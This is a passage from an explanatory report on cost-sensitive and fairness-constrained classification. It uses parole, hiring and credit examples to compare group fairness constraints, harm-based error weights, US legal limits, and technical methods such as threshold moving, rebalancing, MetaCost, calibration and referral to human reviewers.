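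Groups A and B from the previous section can illustrate one round. Each group has 100 prisoners, each with a calibrated risk of either 20% or 60%, and the board wants the two groups to have equal rates of unwarranted denial.

1. The procedure starts with no adjustment. Both errors cost 1, so the classifier denies parole at a risk of 50% or more.
2. It measures the rates of unwarranted denial. They are 33% in group A, 11% in group B and 21% overall, so A is above the overall rate and B is below it.
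3. It adds a surcharge to the cost of denying would-be successes in group A and gives a discount in group B. The size depends on the procedure's settings. Suppose the surcharge is 0.6. Across all the would-be successes, surcharges and discounts must cancel out. Group A has 60 of these people and B has 72, so the discount is 0.5 (60 × 0.6 = 72 × 0.5).
4. It trains a new classifier with the new costs.

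| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be successes | 60 | 72 |
| Unwarranted denials before the round | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |
| New cost of an unwarranted denial | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Cost of an unwarranted grant | 1 | 1 |
| New threshold for denial | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Unwarranted denials after the round | 0 (0%) | 8 (11%) |

The new rule releases everyone in group A, so B now has the higher rate. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes this kind of overshoot, in which giving a group more weight narrows a gap up to a point and then opens one in the other direction. In later rounds the procedure reduces the surcharge, and its final result is a random mix of the classifiers it has trained. Here the board would use the first rule a third of the time and the second two-thirds, which brings both groups' rates to 11%.

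A prisoner in group A with a 60% risk would then face a lottery with a one-in-three chance of being refused parole. Many people would object to that. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that searches for a single fixed classifier, but it may be less accurate or leave a small gap.

The lottery works only if the board is indifferent between denying and releasing those prisoners, so group A's threshold must be exactly 60%. That implies a cost of 1.5 for an unwarranted denial in group A. Because surcharges and discounts cancel out, the cost in group B is about 0.58. The constraint makes an unwarranted denial in group A count 2.6 times as much as one in group B, although nobody has measured the harm from either.

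The implied weight on a prisoner's lost years also depends partly on how large each group is relative to the other. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, calculated the most accurate thresholds that keep two groups' denial rates within a chosen distance of each other. The thresholds move away from 50% in opposite directions, and the smaller group's moves further. If a group that makes up 20% of prisoners has its threshold raised to 60%, everyone else's falls to 47.5%. If the groups were the same size, the other threshold would fall to 40%.

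Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, including 7,918 people from the COMPAS data. Nearly all the methods they compared could greatly reduce the gaps with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data. This result need not conflict with the 7% rise in violent crime in Broward County, because a small fall in accuracy can accompany a larger rise in crime. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and 100 of the people it releases commit violent crimes. A 7% rise means seven more offenders released and, if the number of detainees is fixed, seven more unwarranted detentions. These 14 extra errors lower accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

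### Allowing a small gap

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a compromise between the first and third policies. The designer gives each error a cost and minimizes the weighted total, while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. They argue that this makes a solution easier to find than requiring exact equality would, can improve accuracy, and makes the choice of costs explicit.

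In the example of groups A and B, the single threshold produces 54 errors among 200 prisoners. Requiring exact equality raises this to about 61, and allowing a tolerance of five percentage points lowers it to about 59. That reduction is modest, and Wu and colleagues report no experiment measuring its size in practice.

Constraining false negatives is a problem for parole if "positive" means "will reoffend", because a false negative is then an unwarranted grant. The constraint would even out how often the board releases future offenders in each group, but might not reduce the gap in unwarranted denials. A board that wants to protect people who would not reoffend should apply the tolerance to false positives instead. The article is inconsistent on this point, since it treats wrongly refusing someone a credit card as the worse error and gives false negatives the smaller weight, but keeps only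 false negatives in its simplified formula.

A tolerance also has to apply to particular groups, and the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Wu and colleagues mention surveys with six options for religion, seven for race and 20 for country of origin. These make 840 combinations, many of which would have too few members for anyone to estimate an error rate.

A parole board also cannot close every gap between groups at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on the errors of any rule that equalizes both error rates when base rates differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of prisoners in one and 30% in the other would fail on parole. If the board equalizes both error rates and also keeps the groups' overall denial rates within 10 percentage points of each other, it must get at least 20% of cases wrong. If it makes the denial rates identical,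 it must get at least 40% wrong, which is no better than releasing everyone.

### Weights based on harm

The second policy starts from the harm errors cause. In *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018) argue that any judgment of fairness must consider a decision's foreseeable effects on people's well-being. They call a decision regressive, and therefore unfair, if its social benefits come with greater harm to members of disadvantaged groups. A classifier with equal error rates for two groups could still fail this test if each error did more harm in one of them.

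*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) applies similar reasoning to loans. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so refusing a creditworthy poor applicant does more harm. The paper proposes grouping applicants by income and equalizing each group's expected harm from unwarranted denials, calculated as the error rate multiplied by the harm of each error. If a denial hurts poor applicants four times as much, a lender that refuses 20% of creditworthy rich applicants may refuse only 5% of creditworthy poor ones.

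Equalizing expected harm between groups is stricter than putting the harm into the cost matrix. Suppose an unwarranted denial of parole is twice as bad in one group as in the other, where both errors are equally bad. With the cost matrix, the board denies parole above a 67% risk of reoffending in the first group and 50% in the second, and accepts whatever error rates follow. Equalizing expected harm would require the first group's rate of unwarranted denials to be exactly half the second's, even if the board had to deny parole to low-risk prisoners in the second group. Using the cost matrix seems better, because the board never has to deny someone parole merely to balance the figures.

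The main difficulty with group weights is that members of a group differ. Suppose that a mistaken denial does five units of harm to the quarter of a group who have dependent children and one unit to the rest, for an average of two. If an unwarranted grant costs one unit, a group weight would deny anyone whose grant is more than 67% likely to be unwarranted. Individual weights would set that threshold at 83% for the parents and 50% for the others. The group weight is therefore too strict with the parents and too lenient with the rest of the group. It also does not help parents outside the group.

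A designer can base the weight on whatever causes the extra harm. Ramnarayan uses income, and in hiring, the evidence on household spending supports basing the weight on lack of savings rather than race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar point about detaining a defendant who is her children's only caretaker. However, using more facts requires more labelled examples, and Ramnarayan estimates that the number needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of facts.

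Some harm may fall on a group as a whole. Ramnarayan writes that Altman and colleagues use the example of wrongful imprisonment in African-American communities. When a neighborhood has lost many of its parents and earners to prison, one more unwarranted denial of parole may do more damage than it would elsewhere, even if the prisoner suffers no more than anyone else. That would be a reason for a higher weight, though it supports weighting by neighborhood imprisonment rates more directly than weighting by race. A parole board would also have to count the harm that new crimes do in the same neighborhoods.

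### A test with group-specific costs

In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained several models on the Broward County data using group weights. They took the costs of detention and crime from a cost-benefit study of pretrial detention, which let the costs vary with the charge and the length of detention. They then gave Black defendants a scaling factor of two.

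| Model | Costs used in training | Total cost | Unwarranted detentions | Unwarranted releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Equal | 6,680 | 105 | 577 |
| Logistic regression | Unequal | 5,909 | 143 | 549 |
| Neural network | Equal | 6,256 | 115 | 553 |
| Neural network | Unequal | 5,442 | 140 | 519 |

The unequal costs reduced the total by 12% in the logistic regression and 13% in the neural network, but they did so by detaining more people. Unwarranted detentions in the logistic regression rose by more than a third. The article's title refers to "racial justice", but the results combine all races, so they do not show whether the model protected Black defendants from unwarranted detention. The scheme also differs from equal costs in several ways, so the effect of the scaling factor alone is unknown.

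Judging by its formula, the factor may have worked against Black defendants. It doubles the cost of an unwarranted detention, but also the cost of an unwarranted release and the benefit of detaining someone who would have reoffended. Only the cost of detaining a would-be reoffender stays the same. For example, if detaining a white defendant costs 10, releasing a reoffender costs 25, and detaining one brings a benefit of 15 before the cost of detention, the court would detain him when his risk of reoffending is above 25%. For a Black defendant with the same charge and length of detention, the doubled figures lower that threshold to 22%.

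Babii and colleagues also describe a version with a separate weight for each error, which could avoid this. A designer who wanted fewer unwarranted detentions of Black defendants would raise the weight on that error alone, and then have to explain why that error was more harmful.

### When protection backfires

A fairness rule can make the group it is meant to protect worse off. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) say one cause is that regulators misjudge how much people value a favorable decision.

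Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and a job is worth one unit of benefit to members of the first group and two units to members of the second. The first group is worse off, with an average benefit of 0.5 against 0.8. A regulator who assumes that a job is worth the same to everyone will think the second group is worse off, and may require equal hiring rates. If the employer responds by hiring 45% of each, the rule takes jobs from the group that was already worse off, and the average benefits become 0.45 and 0.9.

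Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that such a rule helps the disadvantaged group as long as the regulator correctly identifies that group, even if the regulator does not know the exact benefit. This is encouraging for harm-based policies, because rough measurements may show which group is worse off even when they cannot set a precise ratio.

They also describe two other ways protection can fail. One study found that "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records, reduced minority applicants' chances of getting a job. Another showed that a lender under pressure to equalize its decisions may lend to people likely to default, which damages their group's credit scores. The parole equivalent would be releasing high-risk prisoners who soon return to prison with a new conviction. A board that weighs both errors already accounts for part of that harm, but a rule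 based only on the gap in unwarranted denials does not.

### Group thresholds in American law

A threshold that openly depends on race is plainly disparate treatment, because two people with the same score get different decisions. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that rejected applicants of one race at a risk of 0.5 and those of another at 0.6 would almost certainly break this rule, however good its evidence about harm.

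Parole boards are public bodies, so the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause also applies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts use. A state would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the thresholds and could not achieve the same end with less reliance on race. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding test to distinctions by sex.

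A designer might try to avoid the problem by using group costs only in training. Agarwal and colleagues' method uses each person's group during training but not when making decisions, so the finished classifier can treat identical records identically. The designer has still chosen the rule with race in mind, though, and the rule may use other facts as proxies for race, like the sliding threshold described above. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that courts and agencies should accept some fairness techniques of this general kind without treating them as disparate treatment, but employers cannot rely on this because it is a proposal for how the law should develop.

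The federal government has gone beyond dropping investigations in its retreat from disparate impact liability, which gave employers a legal reason to look for such gaps. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that tests and other selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and that only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion found disparate impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional because it puts too much emphasis on traits such as race. Tech Policy Press' *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* disputes this reasoning, arguing that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every race and sex equally.

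Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, as Government Executive (2026) noted in May, so an employer cannot safely ignore a gap between groups in its results. It cannot close the gap by setting different cutoffs by race, but it can look for an equally useful test with a smaller gap.

Prisoners have fewer options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers state agencies that receive federal money, but Government Executive notes that private plaintiffs cannot enforce its disparate impact regulations, so prisoners depend on federal agencies to enforce them.

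Weights based on individual circumstances are easier to defend than weights based on group membership. A parole board could give more weight to an unwarranted denial when a prisoner has young children, and apply the same rule to prisoners of every race. The rule might still help some groups more than others, and opponents could challenge it if they had evidence that the board chose it to produce that effect.

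## Methods that make a classifier respect unequal costs

After a parole board or employer chooses a cost ratio, a developer has to make the classifier reflect it by changing the training data, the penalty for mistakes or the decision threshold.

A parole board that considers a missed offence ten times as bad as an unwarranted denial should deny parole when the risk of an offence is 1/11 (9.1%) or more. Suppose the board has records of 1,000 people released on parole, of whom 200 failed and 800 succeeded.

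### Correcting the scores and moving the threshold

The simplest method leaves the training procedure alone:

1. Train a model on 600 of the records to estimate each person's risk of failing.
2. Score another 200 people and compare the scores with what those people did. If only 10% of the people scored around 20% failed, correct the scores.
3. Deny parole to anyone whose corrected risk is 9.1% or more.
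4. Apply this rule to the last 200 records and add up the costs of its errors.

The second step is calibration. Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, describe three common ways to do it. Two of them work with the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, so that a 20% risk is odds of 0.25. Platt scaling uses the formula

log odds of corrected score = A × log odds of raw score + B

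and the developer chooses A and B to fit the outcomes. Temperature scaling leaves out B. It can correct scores that are too extreme or too cautious, but a score of 50% stays at 50% whatever A is, so it cannot repair scores that are all too high. Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises, so it never reverses the order of two people.

Only calibration near the threshold affects decisions. If people with a score of 70% have a true risk of 90%, the board will deny them parole either way. But an error that crosses the threshold, like the earlier score of 12% for a true risk of 6%, leads to wrong denials.

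Moving the threshold has a practical advantage over every other method, because a change in the cost ratio does not require any retraining.

The method also works for any system that produces a probability, including a language model. An employer that screens applications with one could write the cost ratio into its instructions, but the model may not apply the threshold that the ratio implies. The employer could test this by having the model sort the same past hires under ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The risk at which it starts rejecting people should be about 9%, 50% and 91% respectively. It is safer to ask the model for a probability of failure, calibrate that number against past results and apply the threshold in ordinary software, where anyone can check it.

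Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, propose searching for the threshold instead of calculating it. The developer splits the records into ten parts, trains a model on nine, uses it to score the tenth, and repeats this until every record has a score from a model that was not trained on it. The developer then tries each score as a threshold and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. If two thresholds tie, Sheng and Ling choose the one whose neighbors also have low costs, since a small change in the data is less likely to make it a poor choice.

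This search for a threshold can make up for faulty scores. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the recorded facts about a person as independent of each other within each class. Naive Bayes tends to rank people correctly but give them probabilities too close to 0 or 1. However, a threshold chosen this way reflects both the costs and the scores' faults, so an outsider cannot work out the board's cost ratio from it.

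### Changing the training data

Another approach is to change the mix of training records until a standard classifier, with its usual 50% threshold, makes the right decisions. If "negative" means a success on parole, Elkan proved that the developer should multiply the number of negative records by

p\* / (1 − p\*) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

where p\* is the threshold the board wants and p₀ is the one the training procedure uses. For thresholds of 1/11 and 1/2, this gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The developer therefore keeps all 200 failures and a random 80 of the 800 successes.

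The formula works by changing the odds. Among people with a risk of 1/11, there are ten successes for each failure. After the developer removes nine-tenths of the successes, one success remains for each failure, and the model estimates a risk of 50%. By the same arithmetic, a true risk of 12% becomes 58%, so the board denies parole, and a true risk of 5% becomes 34%, so the board grants it.

A developer can easily apply the factor in the wrong direction. Multiplying the successes by ten would produce a classifier that denies parole only when the risk reaches 90.9%.

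Deleting records wastes the information in 720 people's histories. The developer could instead copy each failure ten times, but the model may then memorize the details of those 200 people. If the software accepts weights, giving each success a weight of 0.1 avoids both problems.

Elkan expected rebalancing to have little useful effect on two common kinds of classifier, despite his formula for it. A Bayesian classifier models the people who failed and the people who succeeded separately, then combines the two models with the base rate. Removing successes at random changes only the base rate, so the developer could get the same effect by moving the threshold.

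A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether a prisoner is under 25. The training procedure picks each question for how well it separates failures from successes. Elkan proved that, for one measure of separation, the mix of failures and successes in the training records doesn't affect which questions are picked. Other common measures are similar, so changing the mix usually changes the tree little.

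Pruning, which cuts back branches that seem unnecessary, is an exception. When failures are rare, the widely used program C4.5 often prunes away the whole tree and predicts success for everyone. Elkan therefore advises leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its risk estimates. Under Laplace smoothing, if k of the n people on a branch failed, the estimated risk is (k + 1) / (n + 2) instead of k / n.

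Smoothing prevents extreme estimates from a few cases, but it pulls estimates toward 50%, which can push them over a low threshold. If a branch holds nine people or fewer and none of them failed, the smoothed risk is at least 1/11, so the board would deny parole to everyone in that branch. Pulling the estimates toward the 20% base rate with the same strength would cause these denials only in branches with one or two people. For a group with few records, the choice of smoothing formula could determine who gets parole.

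Many developers rebalance data for a different reason. They worry that a model will neglect a rare outcome, so they make the two classes equal in size. By Elkan's formula, this also sets a cost ratio. Keeping 200 of the board's 800 successes, a factor of 0.25, moves the threshold to 20%, which treats a missed offence as four times as bad as an unwarranted denial. Equalizing the classes would give a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in a state where 40% of parolees fail, and 99 to 1 for an outcome that affects 1% of people. The base rate sets these ratios, without anyone considering how bad the errors are.

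### When each record has its own cost

With a single cost factor, failing to predict a robbery by a parolee counts the same as failing to predict a bicycle theft. Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe devised a method for costs that vary from person to person. The developer assigns each record the cost of misclassifying that person, then keeps the record with a probability equal to its cost divided by the highest cost in the data.

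Suppose that 150 of the board's 200 failures were thefts, with a cost of 5 each, and 50 were robberies, with a cost of 20 each. Wrongly denying parole to any of the 800 successes costs 1. The developer keeps every robbery, a quarter of the thefts and a twentieth of the successes, or about 50, 38 and 40 records. An ordinary classifier that minimizes errors on this sample will also tend to minimize cost.

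A sample of about 128 records is small, so the developer draws several, trains a classifier on each and combines their decisions. Very high costs make the samples even smaller. If the data included a murder with a cost of 1,000, the developer would keep on average fewer than one of the 800 successes in each sample.

The method suits parole because nobody knows in advance which offence a prisoner might commit. Moving the threshold would require one model to predict the chance of an offence and another to predict how serious it would be. This method draws both from past records at once, though the board still has to assign a numerical value to every outcome.

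### Relabelling with MetaCost

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos introduced in 1999, changes the labels instead of the mix of records. For the parole board, it works like this:

1. Draw many random samples from the 1,000 records and train a model on each.
2. Average the models' estimates of each former prisoner's risk.
3. Give everyone with an average of 9.1% or more the label "deny" and everyone else the label "release", whatever they actually did.
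4. Train one ordinary classifier to predict the new labels.

A man with an estimated risk of 12% who completed his parole without trouble therefore gets the label "deny". The label records which decision has the lower expected cost for people like him, not whether he failed.

According to Waikato's *Metacost*, a documentation page for the machine-learning toolkit Weka, MetaCost should give results similar to averaging many models and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. MetaCost produces a single classifier, however, which runs faster. If that classifier is readable, as a small decision tree is, a prisoner could see why it denied him parole. But the final classifier no longer estimates anyone's risk, and if the parole board changes its cost ratio, the developer has to relabel the records and retrain it.

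### Weighted penalties and boosting

Many training procedures accept a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. If the developer multiplies the penalty for failures by ten, a model that fits the data well will turn a true risk of p into a score of 10p / (10p + 1 − p). Rebalancing has the same effect, so a 12% risk again becomes 58% and the right threshold is again 50%. A developer who weights the penalties and also moves the threshold to 9.1% counts the costs twice. The board would then deny parole to anyone with a true risk of about 1% or more.

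Weighted penalties can work better than moving the threshold when a model is too simple for the data. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and the weights influence where it fits best.

Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their decisions by weighted vote. After each round, it gives more weight to the records that the latest classifier got wrong. Cost-sensitive versions give extra weight to the costlier mistakes. *A Comparative Study of Cost-Sensitive Boosting Algorithms* found that these versions tend to minimize the number of costly errors rather than the total cost. For the parole board, that would mean reducing missed offences even where the additional unwarranted denials do more harm.

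By 2016, researchers had proposed 15 cost-sensitive versions of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting procedure. In tests on 18 public datasets, with cost ratios of up to 100 to 1 in either direction, three methods, including ordinary AdaBoost with a moved threshold, did about equally well after calibration and outperformed the rest. Calibration used a third of the training records, which slightly hurt performance when the costs were equal, but its benefits outweighed this loss as the costs became more unequal. These results give little reason to choose a special boosting procedure over ordinary AdaBoost with calibration and a moved threshold.

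### How the methods compare

Sheng and Ling compared their threshold search with three alternatives on 12 small public datasets, using C4.5 decision trees. They tried cost ratios of 2, 5, 10 and 20 to 1, and counted a method as better on a dataset if it had the lower cost at three or more of the four ratios.

| Alternative | Datasets where threshold search was better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
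| MetaCost | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Choosing the lowest expected cost for each new case | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighting the training records | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The search also beat the calculated threshold on nine of the 12 datasets. This is consistent with the derivation of that threshold, which requires true probabilities. Decision trees' raw estimates are often poor, and the search can compensate for that. Sheng and Ling did not test the calculated threshold on calibrated scores.

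On nine datasets, the calculated threshold did better than choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost, although the two rules should make identical decisions from the same probabilities. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from how the software combined the trees rather than from the methods themselves.

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more thoroughly, because many diseases are rare. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on three balanced versions. They made the first version by deleting benign cases, the second by duplicating malignant cases, and the third with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by blending similar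 real ones.

All the models were about equally good at ranking a woman with cancer above one without it, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk. Given the error that van den Goorbergh and colleagues report, a woman with a true risk of 20% would have received an estimate of about 50%.

| Training data | Threshold | Cancers detected | Benign tumors correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
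| Original | 50% | 29–31% | 96% |
| Original with a moved threshold, or balanced | 19.2% or 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% |

Moving the threshold on the original model detected about as many cancers as balancing did and left the probabilities unchanged, although balancing seems to help when compared with the original model at a 50% threshold.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and base rate, training models on 2,000 generated datasets for each. Balancing distorted the scores most for rare outcomes, but the distortion was still substantial at a 30% base rate, which is closer to the usual figures for parole. At that rate, balancing roughly doubled the predicted odds or worse, so a prisoner with a true risk of 9.1% would get a score of about 17% or more. Adjusting the scores afterwards corrected their average level, but a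 model trained on unaltered data would not have needed that correction.

These tests covered only logistic regression. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended them to ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and to a range of models, including random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. None of the three kinds of balancing reliably improved the ranking of patients, and all three made the probabilities less accurate overall. The one clear gain in ranking came from deleting records for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, but this also increased the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118.

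Andersen and colleagues advise developers to train on the original data, report calibration and use a threshold or another cost-sensitive decision rule to get the desired balance of errors. They also describe simulations that Carriero and colleagues published in 2025, in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage from balancing the data. Elkan's 2001 advice has therefore held up well, even with newer models.

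There may be exceptions. Andersen and colleagues tested only rebalancing to equal class sizes, and milder rebalancing might do less harm. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites a review that found that the effects of resampling and cost-sensitive training depend on the setting. A parole agency with an unusual model could still try weighting if it uses fresh records to compare the result with moving the threshold on a calibrated score.

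### When the scores are wrong for one group

A correct threshold can still produce the wrong decisions for one group if the scores for that group are poorly calibrated. Suppose a score reports twice the true odds of failure for members of one group and is accurate for everyone else. The threshold of 9.1% corresponds to odds of 0.1, so the board starts denying parole to members of that group at true odds of 0.05, a risk of 4.8%. The board therefore unintentionally treats a missed offence as 20 times as bad as an unwarranted denial for that group, but ten times as bad for everyone else.

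A calibration check on the whole population can miss scores that are wrong for part of it. If half of the people with a score of 12% have a true risk of 6%, and half have a true risk of 18%, about 12% of them will fail and the score will look calibrated. The board will deny parole to all of them, although by its own values it should release half. If the two halves are different racial groups, everyone wrongly denied parole will be of the same race.

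The obvious fix is to calibrate the scores separately for each group, but this requires using each person's group, and US law bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. A group may also be too small to calibrate reliably. With only ten of its members in the calibration records, chance could hide the difference between a 6% and an 18% risk.

Instead of using group membership, a developer can collect the kind of extra facts that Reich recommends, in this case facts that separate the people at 6% from those at 18%. Neither method can correct a biased label, such as an arrest record shaped by uneven policing.

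### What cost-aware calibration adds

Ordinary calibration treats a risk estimate that is ten percentage points too high as equally bad as one that is ten points too low. Yang and Bi assign these errors different costs. In their cancer test example, understating a risk is five times as bad as overstating it, so a score of 70% has a cost of 0.1 if the true risk is 60% and 0.5 if it is 80%.

Their main method, MetaCal, is partly based on MetaCost. The developer trains 100 models on random samples of the data and sorts their estimates for each person from lowest to highest. With costs of 5 and 1, the developer takes the 84th lowest estimate, deliberately erring toward overstatement, and then trains a final model to predict these values.

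Yang and Bi tested MetaCal with decision trees on five public datasets. It reduced the cost of miscalibration by 20 to 30% compared with uncorrected scores, while isotonic regression increased that cost on all five. Part of that increase may have occurred because Yang and Bi seem to have fitted isotonic regression to the same records that trained the tree, and a tree's scores for those records are usually overconfident. With random forests, MetaCal beat uncorrected scores on four datasets but roughly doubled the cost on the fifth, which covered credit card defaults.

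A parole board that already has a cost-based threshold should not use scores like MetaCal's. Suppose 100 models give a prisoner an average risk of 7%, but the 91st lowest estimate is 11%. With a cost ratio of ten to one, MetaCal would report 11% and the board would deny parole. But the expected cost of releasing him depends only on the average, 7%, so the board should release him. Overstating risk and then lowering the threshold counts the costs twice. This does the most harm to people whose estimates vary widely, who often belong to groups with few records.

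Yang and Bi distinguish their problem from choosing between two decisions. Cost-aware calibration makes more sense when a person will read the predicted probability and act on it without a fixed threshold, such as a patient deciding whether to ask for another test.

### Predictions that depend on the training sample

A developer normally trains one model on one set of records, but a different set could have led to different decisions. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the COMPAS training data and trained a logistic regression on each. All 100 models predicted that a particular person in the test data would reoffend, but they split 50 to 50 on another person.

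Cooper and colleagues measured how much a person's prediction depends on the training sample. They used "self-consistency", the chance that two models trained on different samples agree about that person. It runs from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. When the researchers trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which records were in the sample.

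People whose estimated risk is near the threshold are the most likely to face an arbitrary decision. If a prisoner's estimate typically varies by three percentage points from sample to sample and averages 9%, about half of the models would put him above the 9.1% threshold for denying parole. If it averages 20%, almost all of them would. Changing the cost ratio moves the threshold, and so changes which people face an arbitrary decision. At a threshold of 9.1%, they are mostly prisoners with a low risk.

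Averaging many models makes decisions more stable, but it does not settle cases where the models split evenly. Cooper and colleagues therefore let their system abstain unless self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. With random forests, this would leave almost half of the people in the COMPAS data without a prediction.

When a classifier abstains, the cases it leaves out are often ones it would have got wrong. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, single random forests had an error rate of 17%. With abstention, the error rate was 8% among people who received a prediction, and would have been close to 40% among those who did not. A second version, which averages groups of models before checking whether they agree, abstained less often but had an error rate of 14%.

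For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend was:

| | Non-white defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, on average | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 points |
| With abstention | 11.4% | 8.4% | 3.0 points |
| With averaging, then abstention | 12.9% | 11.1% | 1.8 points |

Self-consistency was almost the same for both groups, so arbitrary predictions were about equally common in both. Cooper and colleagues argue that much of the unfairness in published experiments comes from relying on a few unstable models, and that most of it disappears after averaging. This argument is a good reason to distrust a comparison of two or three models. It does not explain the gap that ProPublica found, because ProPublica studied the scores the commercial COMPAS tool gave defendants, while Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same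 people's records.

### Referring cases to a person

When a classifier abstains, someone else has to decide the case. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, showed that if every error costs 1 and a referral costs r, the classifier should refer a case whenever the more likely label has a probability greater than r of being wrong.

The same reasoning works with unequal costs. As before, denial costs (1 − p)D on average and release costs pG, where D and G are the costs of an unwarranted denial and an unwarranted grant and p is the risk of failure. Referral is the cheapest option if r is lower than both, which is true when

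r / G < p < 1 − r / D

For the parole board, denying parole to someone who would not reoffend costs 1 (D), and granting it to someone who would reoffend costs 10 (G). If a referral costs 0.5, the board should refer everyone with a risk between 5% and 50%. For 100 prisoners with a 12% risk, denying parole to all of them would cost 88, while referring them all would cost 50.

But r has to include the mistakes that the reviewer will make. Suppose that staff time costs 0.1 for each case, and that the reviewer gets 30% of would-be successes and 30% of would-be failures wrong, whatever their score. Referral then costs

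0.1 + 0.3(1 − p) + 0.3 × 10p = 0.4 + 2.7p

Referral has the lowest cost only for risks between about 5.5% and 16%. If the reviewer were wrong half the time, referral would never be worth it. A hearing helps only if the reviewer can learn something missing from the score, such as whether a prisoner has a job and a place to live. A reviewer who sees only the same file may add delay but correct few errors. A parole official who fears being blamed for a crime may also deny most of the referred cases, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to catch unwarranted denials.

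Chow's rule selects different people from Cooper and colleagues' method. If nearly every model estimates a prisoner's risk at about 12%, their method would deny him parole automatically, because the estimates are consistently above the threshold. Chow's rule would give him a hearing, because there is still an 88% chance that denial is a mistake. Chow's rule seems better for parole because it accounts for the harm from a wrong decision. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that the estimate of p may be wrong.

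Referral rates can also differ between groups. On the Adult data, Cooper and colleagues' system abstained more often for men than for women. They argue that uneven referral may be better than more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions about one group. Whether it is better depends on what referral involves. An applicant who waits three weeks for a manager to read her file may lose the job to someone the software approved on the first day.

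Louisiana's 2024 law does the opposite of Chow's rule. It denies a hearing to a prisoner whose TIGER score is just above the "low risk" limit, even though his case is among those where a hearing could be most useful.

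## Comparing classifiers when costs are disputed and errors go unobserved

A parole board can compare two classifiers by multiplying the number of each type of error by its cost and choosing the classifier with the lower total. In practice, it may know neither the costs nor the counts. Board members may disagree about how bad a missed offence is, and nobody can count the unwarranted denials, because prisoners denied parole never get the chance to show they would not reoffend.

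### Plotting the two error rates

A board that cannot agree on a cost ratio can start by plotting each classifier's error rates on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph. For parole, the horizontal axis shows the share of would-be successes whom the classifier denies, and the vertical axis shows the share of would-be failures whom it denies. A yes-or-no classifier appears as a single point, while a score produces a curve with one point for each possible threshold. Releasing everyone falls at the bottom left corner, denying everyone at the top right, and a perfect classifier would be at the top left.

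If one curve is above another everywhere, its classifier is better at any cost ratio. This seems to be rare. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best throughout.

When curves cross, the choice depends on the costs. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, showed how to read the choice from the graph. As before, D is the cost of an unwarranted denial and G the cost of an unwarranted grant. Moving right on the graph adds unwarranted denials, while moving up removes unwarranted grants. The two effects cancel out along any line with

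slope = (D × share who would succeed) / (G × share who would fail)

so all classifiers on such a line have the same expected cost. Lines nearer the top left corner are cheaper. To find the best classifier, the board slides a line with this slope in from that corner until it touches a point.

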